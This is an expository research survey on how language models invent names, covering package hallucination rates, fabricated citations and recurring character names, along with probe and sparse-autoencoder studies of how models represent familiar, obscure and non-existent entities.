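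Invented names can be measured most exactly for software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each registry has a complete list of its packages, so the names a model gives can be checked against it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7 per cent.

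Those rates are also out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and later checked the names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was within that range at 4.8 per cent, whereas in 2024 open models did far worse than commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models which packages a task or a piece of code required, while Churilov took them from the code itself. Weaker models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, at least two of which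 have under 2 billion parameters.

A name missing from even a complete list may refer to something real. For example, programmers install the image-processing package opencv-python but call it cv2 in their code. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct names of this kind as inventions. Removing them was the largest single reason the rates in the latest version are about a fifth lower.

### How a name comes together, and why it comes back

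A model writes a name one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

P(name) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

This procedure does not compare the finished name with a list of real ones. Any information the model has about which names are real can help only by changing the individual probabilities. That information may also come too late, because unless the model has selected the full name in advance, it cannot recognize the name as unfamiliar until most of it is already in the answer.

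In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts that the security researcher Bar Lanyado found models repeatedly telling programmers to install "huggingface-cli". The correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Hugging Face is a real company, "cli" is the usual abbreviation for a command-line interface, and hyphens are common in package names, so each part of the invented name was likely. Models make up paper titles in the same way. One model produced "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", which could combine a real title about grid computing with another about access control in the cloud.

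Most invented package names differ from real ones by more than a spelling mistake. Spracklen and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. One or two changes were enough for 13.4 per cent of the names, but 48.6 per cent needed six or more. Some of the invented Python names (8.7 per cent) belonged to real JavaScript packages, which are in a different registry from the one where the code would look.

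Models often invent the same name again when given the same prompt. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented software package and ran each one ten more times. The invented name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent. These figures show that the names did not all have the same chance of returning. A chance of about 0.92 per run would explain the 43 per cent, but then almost every name would have returned at least once. Some invented names must be nearly certain to follow a particular prompt, while others result from an unlikely draw.

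A model's weights do not change between runs, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities for the first token, and a made-up name with a high probability will keep appearing. In the study of eight models, always choosing the most probable token reduced the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7 to 19.3 per cent.

Different models invent the same name less often. In 2024, 81 per cent of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models had invented, and 54 of them were one character away from the name of a registered package. He suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far. He could not test either explanation, because most of the companies do not publish their training data.

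### Whether a model can tell an invention from a memory

One test is to ask the model about a name it has just produced. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models list five titles for each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact wording found nothing. They then asked each model ten times whether each paper it had listed existed, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. As an indirect test, they asked the model in three separate conversations who wrote the paper, then had it rate how well the three lists agreed. A model that had learned about a real paper should give the same authors each time, whereas guesses should vary.

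For GPT-4, the best direct question separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.89, and the indirect question scored 0.88. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

The indirect question measures recall, so it can make an invented title look real or a real title look invented. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then named the same two authors in all three conversations, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model may also recognize a real title but be unable to recall who wrote it. Famous fictional books would also give a model something to recall, as the fictional river Anduin does. A model would probably name Abdul Alhazred every time as the author of the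 *Necronomicon*, a book that exists only in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models about packages directly, three of them told real names from invented ones more than 75 per cent of the time. The results give little support to the researchers' suggestion that models implicitly understand their own patterns of error. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for both precision and recall on names it had produced itself, and 0.91 for both on names from other models. DeepSeek's scores on the two sets were also about equal. If these models recognized their own inventions, they should have done better on them. More likely, they judged any name by how familiar or plausible it looked.

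Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe to detect invented names, dates and references from a model's activations as it writes. For training data, they had models write long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinated and gave each token its entity's label.

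The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6 per cent of them but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details.

The probe gives each token i a score between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's residual stream vector about 95 per cent of the way through the layers, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a birth year. A stronger version, called a LoRA probe, also trains small adjustments to the layers below.

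The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the baseline for the probes, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, much as Agrawal and colleagues compared lists of authors.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
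| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no medical or mathematical examples from these tests, so they transfer well to new subjects. But they are less reliable than the scores may suggest, since the LoRA probe catches only 72 per cent of hallucinated entities in long factual answers when the threshold is set to wrongly flag one supported entity in ten.

The probes also transfer between models. Obeso and colleagues had one model read another model's answers and applied the reading model's probe. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. The reading model had not produced those names, so its probe could not depend on an internal trace of having made them up. As with the packages, the activations seem to reflect how well a text fits what the reading model has learned, whoever wrote it.

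The probe evidently responds to something broader than whether an entity exists, perhaps to whether the model has support for what the text claims. A wrong birth year counts as hallucinated although the year exists. A real person also counts as hallucinated if the web search finds too little about them, so obscure real names get the same label as invented ones. The mathematics problems contain no invented entities, yet the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones.

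### A name that gains a bearer

In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless package under the name "huggingface-cli", which models had made up. Programmers downloaded it 30,000 times in the next three months. Publishing the package did not change the models already in use. Given the same prompt, such a model would compute the same activations as before and recommend the same package. If it also contained a state that classified the package as non-existent, that state would have become wrong when the package was published.

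Whether a named thing exists therefore depends on more than a model's internal state. At best, an existence marker represents what existed according to the training text, and the world may change after training ends. A later model might learn about the package from new documents, but the old one cannot unless someone trains it further or gives it a search tool. Whether the old model's made-up name then refers to Lanyado's package is a separate question.

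Churilov had to account for such changes to count inventions, so he counted a name as invented if its package was created after the model wrote the name. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 gained a package within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Attackers can find out which names a model tends to invent, register them and wait for programmers to follow the model's advice. Programmers who checked the registry would then find the package and could wrongly conclude that the recommendation was sound.

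At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Models also invent names when users want them to. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four current models five versions of the request "Write a story", repeating each version 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5 per cent contained the name Elias, 16.7 per cent Mara and 13.1 per cent Elara.

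These names are rare in human fiction. Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno could examine the training data for one of the four models, OLMo 3. Elias was uncommon in its web text too, so a name that a model writes often is evidently not always common in its training data. Only 3.8 per cent of the stories from the later stages of OLMo 3's training contained any of the 11 words that dominate the generated stories. The share was higher in the stages that reward preferred answers than in the stage that trains the model on example answers. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that this training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material towards a few safe stories, but have not tested the idea.

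Models' repeated use of the same character names can be reduced. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the most repetitive models gave their most common names to between 30 and 75 characters in a set of 200 stories. One of the paper's remedies reduced this to between 3 and 13.

Suppose a model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne, and in another conversation cites a paper on coastal erosion by an oceanographer of the same name. Neither man exists, and the model may have made up both names in the same way. The story contains no error, because the user asked for an invented character and the model does not present him as real. The citation is false because it presents the oceanographer as a real author.

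An existence marker should classify both men as non-existent. The model should still describe the lighthouse keeper in the story but leave the oceanographer out of the factual answer, so it would also have to distinguish the two kinds of text. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on factual answers, and their main tests include no stories. If the probe flagged only the oceanographer, it would be responding to unsupported claims. If it flagged both men, it might be responding to names that belong to no real person, or just to unfamiliar names.

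## Signals of familiarity read from a model's activations

Researchers can also read a model's activations after it has processed a question but before it starts to answer. The model has not yet made a claim, so a probe can respond only to how the model has processed the name and the question. Brzezinka's July 2026 study of the Polish Bielik models is the most informative experiment of this kind because it includes obscure real names as well as famous and invented ones.

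### Forty-two names of each kind

Brzezinka tested four Bielik models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four domains has 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, which makes 504 questions per model. The famous names include the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the composer Fryderyk Chopin, and the obscure ones include lower-league athletes, small villages and minor authors. The invented names follow Polish word patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

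The question was always the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", or "What is X?" for cities. Brzezinka took the main readings at the last token of the question. Readings at the last token of the name separated the groups slightly better, but invented names are rare strings of letters, which can cause unusual activations regardless of what the model has learned. This effect should be weaker a few ordinary words later.

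Brzezinka trained linear probes on these readings and also tried a measure that needs no training. The idea behind it is that a familiar name might strongly activate a few neurons, while an unfamiliar one might produce activity spread thinly over many. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one layer, that neuron's share of the layer's squared activity is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) adds up the squares of these shares:

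IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, so the first neuron's share is 0.75 and each of the others has a share of 0.083. Squaring these shares and adding them gives an IPR of 0.58. If all four activations are equal, each share is 0.25 and the IPR is 0.25. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is about 1.7 for the uneven activations and 4 for the equal ones.

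Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is high when activity is widely spread. The two measures are called dispersion measures, and Brzezinka reported whichever worked better at its best layer. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score by luck, so Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. One shuffle in twenty reached about 0.71, so a score has to beat that, rather than 0.5, to be good evidence of a real signal.

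The scores also count separation in either direction, so they show that the concentration of activity differs between two groups at the chosen layer, but not that familiar names always have more concentrated activity.

### Famous, obscure and invented names compared

The table gives the AUROC of the better dispersion measure for athletes, with the range over all four domains in the last row.

| Bielik model | Famous against invented | Famous against obscure real | Obscure real against invented |
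|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| All domains | 0.95–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.65–0.82 |

The famous and obscure athletes all exist, so the signal that distinguishes them reflects familiarity rather than existence. The form of their names is also unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups have real Polish names. The number of tokens in a name separated the groups with an AUROC of only 0.69 in the two smaller models and 0.52 in the two larger ones.

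Only the comparison of obscure real names with invented ones bears on existence, since the models should be about equally unfamiliar with both. The smallest model scored 0.70, which shuffled labels sometimes reached in a comparison of the same size. The larger models did somewhat better, and linear probes scored between 0.82 and 0.91, so the activations do differ between the two groups.

An existence marker could produce that difference, but so could a few mentions of a lower-league player in the training text. The form of the invented names could also produce it, because they may combine first names, surnames and endings in ways that are rare among real people. In the two larger models, token count alone separated obscure from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.64. Brzezinka concludes that dispersion measures familiarity and warns against using it to tell obscure entities from non-existent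 ones.

The familiarity signal works across different kinds of entity. Probes trained on athletes, writers or musicians and tested on another of those groups scored between 0.985 and 0.998. Scores fell as low as 0.64 in some tests of transfer to or from cities, partly because the questions about cities were worded differently. When the questions about writers and cities used the same neutral wording, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly, but probes trained on cities scored lower on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98.

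These results come from a single-author preprint that covers entities from one country and questions in one language. Each group had 42 names, so Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences of less than about 0.05. A check with two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which do not specialize in Polish, found a weaker signal. Averaged over the four domains, dispersion scored 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one at separating famous from invented names. It did worst on athletes and musicians, who are often famous only in Poland. This is expected if the signal depends on each model's training data.

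### How much the spelling reveals

A larger study by the same author, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured how much a name's form reveals about whether the entity is real. It used 1,200 real Polish entities, split into ten groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views over 12 months, and 240 invented ones from the same four domains. Although the invented names closely matched the real ones in token count, a simple classifier using only short sequences of letters separated the two with an AUROC of 0.79.

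The next table compares this with readings from the largest model tested in each of four families. Developers made the PLLuM family by training existing models further on Polish text.

| Model | Linear probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Dispersion did worse than the spelling classifier in every model. It separated famous from invented names almost perfectly in the earlier study, but the real names here cover the whole range of popularity. Including obscure real names should make a familiarity measure less accurate, because they are unfamiliar too, but it should not make an existence marker less accurate if the model has learned that those entities exist.

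The linear probes beat the spelling classifier by 0.07 to 0.15, but this margin is hard to attribute to whether the entities exist. Every real entity in the set has a Wikipedia article, so many of them may have appeared in the models' training data. A language model can also pick up subtler patterns in names than a classifier of letter sequences can.

Whether the signal rises with popularity depends on the model. In Bielik 11B, the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views was 0.57. A value of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.36 in the PLLuM models and never exceeded 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, although the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 probes still separated real names from invented ones.

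Either an existence marker or a detector of natural-looking names would produce a score that is high for real names, low for invented ones and almost unaffected by popularity. The second explanation is more plausible for these models because the least popular group includes very short articles that nobody viewed in 12 months, and a model without a focus on Polish is unlikely to have learned much about their subjects. The study suggests adding real entities that became known only after training ended. If a probe separated those from invented names, it could not be relying on anything the model had learned about them.

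The PLLuM models provide the best evidence that exposure to text creates the graded signal, because the models they were trained from are also available for comparison. Further training on Polish text raised the signal's correlation with page views from 0.19 to 0.36 in the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one built on Mistral NeMo 12B. The architecture, tokenizer and size stayed the same.

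Neither of these studies includes well-known fictional entities. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* includes fictional cities but estimates familiarity from a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Its measure is the average probability a model assigns to the object of a statement about a city's location. Across eight models, this average was 0.14 to 0.25 for statements about real cities, 0.15 to 0.19 for fictional cities and about 0.02 for statements with synthetic names. By this measure, fictional cities are nearly as familiar as real ones, and slightly more familiar in one of the models.

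### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

The smallest Bielik model recognizes famous athletes but can seldom describe them correctly, and larger models are more accurate. Each model described the 42 famous athletes five times, and Brzezinka counted an athlete as correct only if an automatic judge accepted all five descriptions. For the two middle-sized models, a strict judge accepted 2 and 10 athletes, and a more lenient judge accepted 16 and 24, so both models fall between the smallest and the largest. In many of the errors, the model identified the right person but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

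The accuracy figures are uncertain. The strict judge also failed some answers because they ran into a length limit. Every judge in the study was a Claude model, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could affect all the counts. Still, the increase with size is large and appears under both judges.

Recognition also seems to improve with model size. In the larger dataset, which covers a range of popularity, the correlation with page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest. The familiarity scores for famous and invented names cannot show whether recognition improves, because the two groups are so easy to separate that even the smallest model comes close to a perfect score.

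Among famous athletes, activations did not reliably indicate which ones a model would describe correctly. A linear probe scored 0.93 in the largest model, but only nine athletes had faulty descriptions. In the smallest model, where correct and faulty descriptions were more evenly split, the probe scored 0.58. When the entities ranged from obscure to famous, a probe trained to separate real from invented names predicted Bielik 11B's wrong answers about real entities with an AUROC of 0.76. Semantic entropy, which needs several sampled answers, scored 0.81 on the same task, though the difference could be due to chance. Familiarity still helped predict errors after controlling for page views and domain. The athlete and Bielik results are compatible because errors are easier to predict when familiarity varies widely.

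Errors about famous people are hard to detect because the model often produces them by recalling something it has learned about the person. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu, because the names "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together. The same model may name Portland as the birthplace of a woman called Brenda Johnston, but without recalling anything about her, because it has learned nothing about her.

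Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

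Probes on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. For errors driven by an association, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.63. The sorting method probably accounts for part of this gap, because it already uses the name's influence on the output. However, the subject's Wikipedia page views, which the sorting doesn't use, show the same pattern. In Llama, page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 and associated errors with one of 0.48, no better than guessing.

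The world championship that the model invents for Lewandowski is probably the same kind of error as the one about Obama's birthplace. The model recognizes the footballer and adds an honour that fits the sort of thing people write about footballers.

### Predicting a correct answer from the question

Other researchers have tried to predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts answering. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) describes simple probes that estimate how accurately a model will answer questions about a subject, such as Napoleon, from how it processes the subject's name. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues used activations from the end of the question. For each of six open models, they averaged the activations separately for trivia questions the model answered correctly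 and those it got wrong. They then scored new questions along the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average.

On new trivia questions, the direction's AUROC for predicting whether a model would answer correctly was between 0.73 and 0.83. Without retraining, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for naming a city's country and 0.68 to 0.83 for giving a person's year of birth, but 0.50 to 0.60, close to guessing, for mathematical word problems. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers about birth years included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its high-scoring wrong answers included the one for A. A. Milne, whose birth it put ten years too late. Milne's name is familiar, so his high score fits the view that the direction partly reflects familiarity.

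Some of this success may come from recognizing hard questions, which requires no information about what the particular model knows. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of each question alone. It beat the activation direction on trivia for five of the six models but did worse on new subjects. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.71 on the question about cities and countries, compared with 0.88 for the activation direction.

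Question text is more informative for some tasks than for others. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier of question text scored 0.74 on BBH, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. The paper's explanation is that the difficulty of a reasoning task is visible in the question, whereas success on a medical question depends on whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

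*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, using activations from early in their written reasoning. It finds that these activations add little to predicting which questions a model will get right, after accounting for each question's difficulty. They still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, but that information must come from the reasoning written so far, since the question is identical in both cases.

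The Bielik experiment largely avoids differences in question difficulty, because within each domain only the name changes. However, the probe may still respond to a surface feature of the name. The same problem arises in other subjects. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of a programming task alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests. The paper therefore removes the part of the activations that length explains linearly before training its probe. One could correct for the token count of names in the same way, but this would not remove more complex spelling patterns.

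Probes that read activations after an answer often score much higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 when the benchmark supplies a true or false answer for the model to process. Those probes classify a completed statement, while Brzezinka's readings come before the model answers, so the two measure different things.

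### Familiarity without abstention

The Bielik models rarely declined to answer questions about athletes, even though two thirds of their answers concerned obscure or invented people. Brzezinka used another language model to classify all 2,520 answers, and it found 2 refusals and 1 hedged answer. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

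The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention but does not prevent it. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. It declined for obscure real people at least as often as for invented ones, so its refusals seem to depend on whether a person is unfamiliar rather than whether they exist.

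Familiarity does not fully explain Gemma's refusals either. In the larger dataset, it declined 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on profession, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* attributes this to a learned caution about biographies. Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B never declined in 1,600 answers each. Further training on Polish text made PLLuM's activations track popularity more closely but did not teach the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

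## Features and circuits for known and unknown entities

A probe can detect a familiarity signal, as it did in the Bielik models, but can't show whether the model uses that signal. To test that, researchers have to change the part of the model that carries the signal and check whether the answers change.

Ferrando and colleagues did this in Google's Gemma 2 models, and Anthropic researchers later traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both groups could make a model decline a question it would normally answer, or invent an answer to a question it would normally decline.

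### Finding latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the answers with the database. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two answers right, and unknown if it got none right. Some labels are probably mistaken, because a model can guess the country of a city that was not in its training data, or can have learned a lot about a song but not the few attributes that Wikidata lists.

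Like the known entities, the unknown ones came from Wikidata, so nearly all of them exist. The search therefore compared real entities that the model could describe with real entities that it could not, and did not look for latents that separate real entities from invented ones.

For each entity, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the name and decomposed it with sparse autoencoders that Google had published for every layer. A latent in these autoencoders is either inactive, with a value of exactly zero, or active, with a value above a learned threshold. The separation score of a latent for known entities is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown names on which it is active:

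s = f(known) − f(unknown)

If a latent is active on 90 of 100 known films and 15 of 100 unknown ones, its score for known entities is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A latent that is active on every film title scores 0, however strong its activation. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction.

A latent with a high score for films might detect only famous films. To find more general latents, the researchers calculated separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. For example, a latent that scores 0.75 for films, 0.80 for players, 0.70 for songs and 0.20 for cities would rank below one that scores between 0.50 and 0.60 for all four, because its lowest score is only 0.20. The researchers also discarded any latent that was active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from the Pile.

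In Gemma 2 2B, separation improved with each layer until about the ninth, then levelled off. The lowest of the four scores also rose towards the middle layers, so the latents there are more general as well as more accurate. The best latent for known entities is in layer 13, and the best for unknown entities is in layer 15.

Small changes to a name can change which latent is active. The known latent is active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown latent on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The names in each pair share words, so the latents must respond to the combination rather than to individual words.

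Ferrando and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the latents respond to how predictable a token is. The word "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while the last token of an unfamiliar name is usually hard to predict. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability the model had given to each token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known latent and zero for the unknown one.

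This check is weak for the known latent, which is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens. For an on-or-off latent that rare, the correlation would be only about 0.08 even if the tokens that activated it were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The known latent may therefore be more active on predictable tokens. A better check would compare only the last tokens of names.

### Changing the latents to change the answers

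To test whether the latents affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted refusals by checking its answers for stock phrases about lacking information. They added each latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction.

Steering with the unknown latent raised the refusal rate to nearly 100 per cent for all four kinds of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known latent reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to describe.

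The researchers also removed the unknown direction from the model by adjusting every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output had no component along that direction. The altered model declined far less often, which suggests that the direction contributes to refusals even without steering.

Steering required adding a vector about twice as long as the original activation vector. If the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added vector and 0.45 with the original activation. A change that large might disrupt the model almost regardless of its direction, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength for comparison.

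The answers did not change smoothly as the steering strength increased. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma answered Berlin without steering. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, and at 400 it replied that it could not find any information about him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, although the players in the data play basketball, and at 1,100 its reply no longer made sense.

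The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the unknown latent still raised refusals, and removing its direction lowered them, but steering with the known latent did not reduce them.

Asking the models directly whether they knew an entity gave a less clear result. Asked "Are you sure you know the player X? Answer yes or no", Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown players. Steering with the unknown latent made it less likely to answer "yes" about known entities, and steering with the known latent made it slightly more likely to answer "yes" about unknown ones.

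### How the latents affect recall

The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head can move different information between tokens. To find the heads that matter for recall, Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from a prompt about a known entity into a prompt about an unknown one, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's answer. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads retrieve facts from that token.

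Two of these later heads are in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head fetches words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", the names of two of his teams, and the layer 20 head fetches "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to the name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown latent reduced that attention even for known entities, and steering with the known latent increased it.

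The researchers compared the latents' effect on attention with that of ten random latents in each model. The known latent raised average attention significantly more than the random latent did in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown latent lowered it significantly in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, ten for Llama and only one for Gemma 2 9B, although the second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine.

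This effect on recall counts against reading the unknown latent as a marker of non-existence. If it were one, activating it for the Danube should still let the model recall that the river flows through Vienna, but it weakens the heads that would retrieve Vienna. We would expect this if the latent signals that the model has nothing to recall about a name, whatever the name refers to.

### Real songs and famous fictional characters

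Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of titles that activated each latent.

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |
| Unknown | 53 | 55 | 76 |

All of these songs exist, but the unknown latent was active on more than half of the titles in every model. The latent evidently responds when a model lacks information about an entity, as with both the new songs and *20 Angry Men*.

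The latents detect missing knowledge imperfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 per cent of the titles activated neither latent. Some new songs may have the same titles as older ones, and the researchers accept that some titles may already have appeared in the training data.

New songs are real but unfamiliar to the model, so they test only one of the two ways that missing knowledge and non-existence can differ. The other is a familiar name for something that does not exist, such as Sherlock Holmes or the river Anduin. If the latents track what a model can recall, the known latent should be active on the Anduin and the unknown latent should not.

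Nobody appears to have systematically compared how the latents for known and unknown entities respond to famous fictional names and to equally familiar real names. Ferrando and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they show how the latents respond to fantasy sentences written by a language model. Some of the sentences mention the Jabberwock and the Philosopher's Stone. Most of the other names, such as Quixium alloy and King Zephyrion, seem to be newly invented.

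Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, assume that familiar fiction counts as known. They give Harry Potter as an example of a known entity and Jaime Vasquez, an artificially generated name, as an example of an unknown one. They use these names as illustrations and do not report a separate test of fictional characters. "Harry Potter" is also an ambiguous example, because it names both a real book series and a fictional boy.

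Their main experiment trains Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to forget real people. The training adjusts a model's weights until a person's name activates the latents for unknown entities instead of those for known ones. In their illustration, the model loses its facts about the novelist Stephen King but still writes fluently. The researchers describe the model as no longer recognizing King. This is more natural than saying that it learns he is not real, which is what the training would teach if these latents marked existence.

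### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a question. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the small neural networks in Claude's layers but uses 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each raises or lowers the others and the output.

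Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word. Claude apologized and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. When the same model was given the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". The guess makes sense as a continuation, since most sentences that begin this way name a sport.

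The attribution graph for the apology contains two competing pathways. In one, the word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports. The other involves a group of "can't answer" features, which are usually active when the assistant corrects a question or lacks the information to answer it. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so Claude declines by default in a conversation. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the refusal. This group also seems to be active by default, since the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names are enough to activate it.

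When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Claude answered "Basketball".

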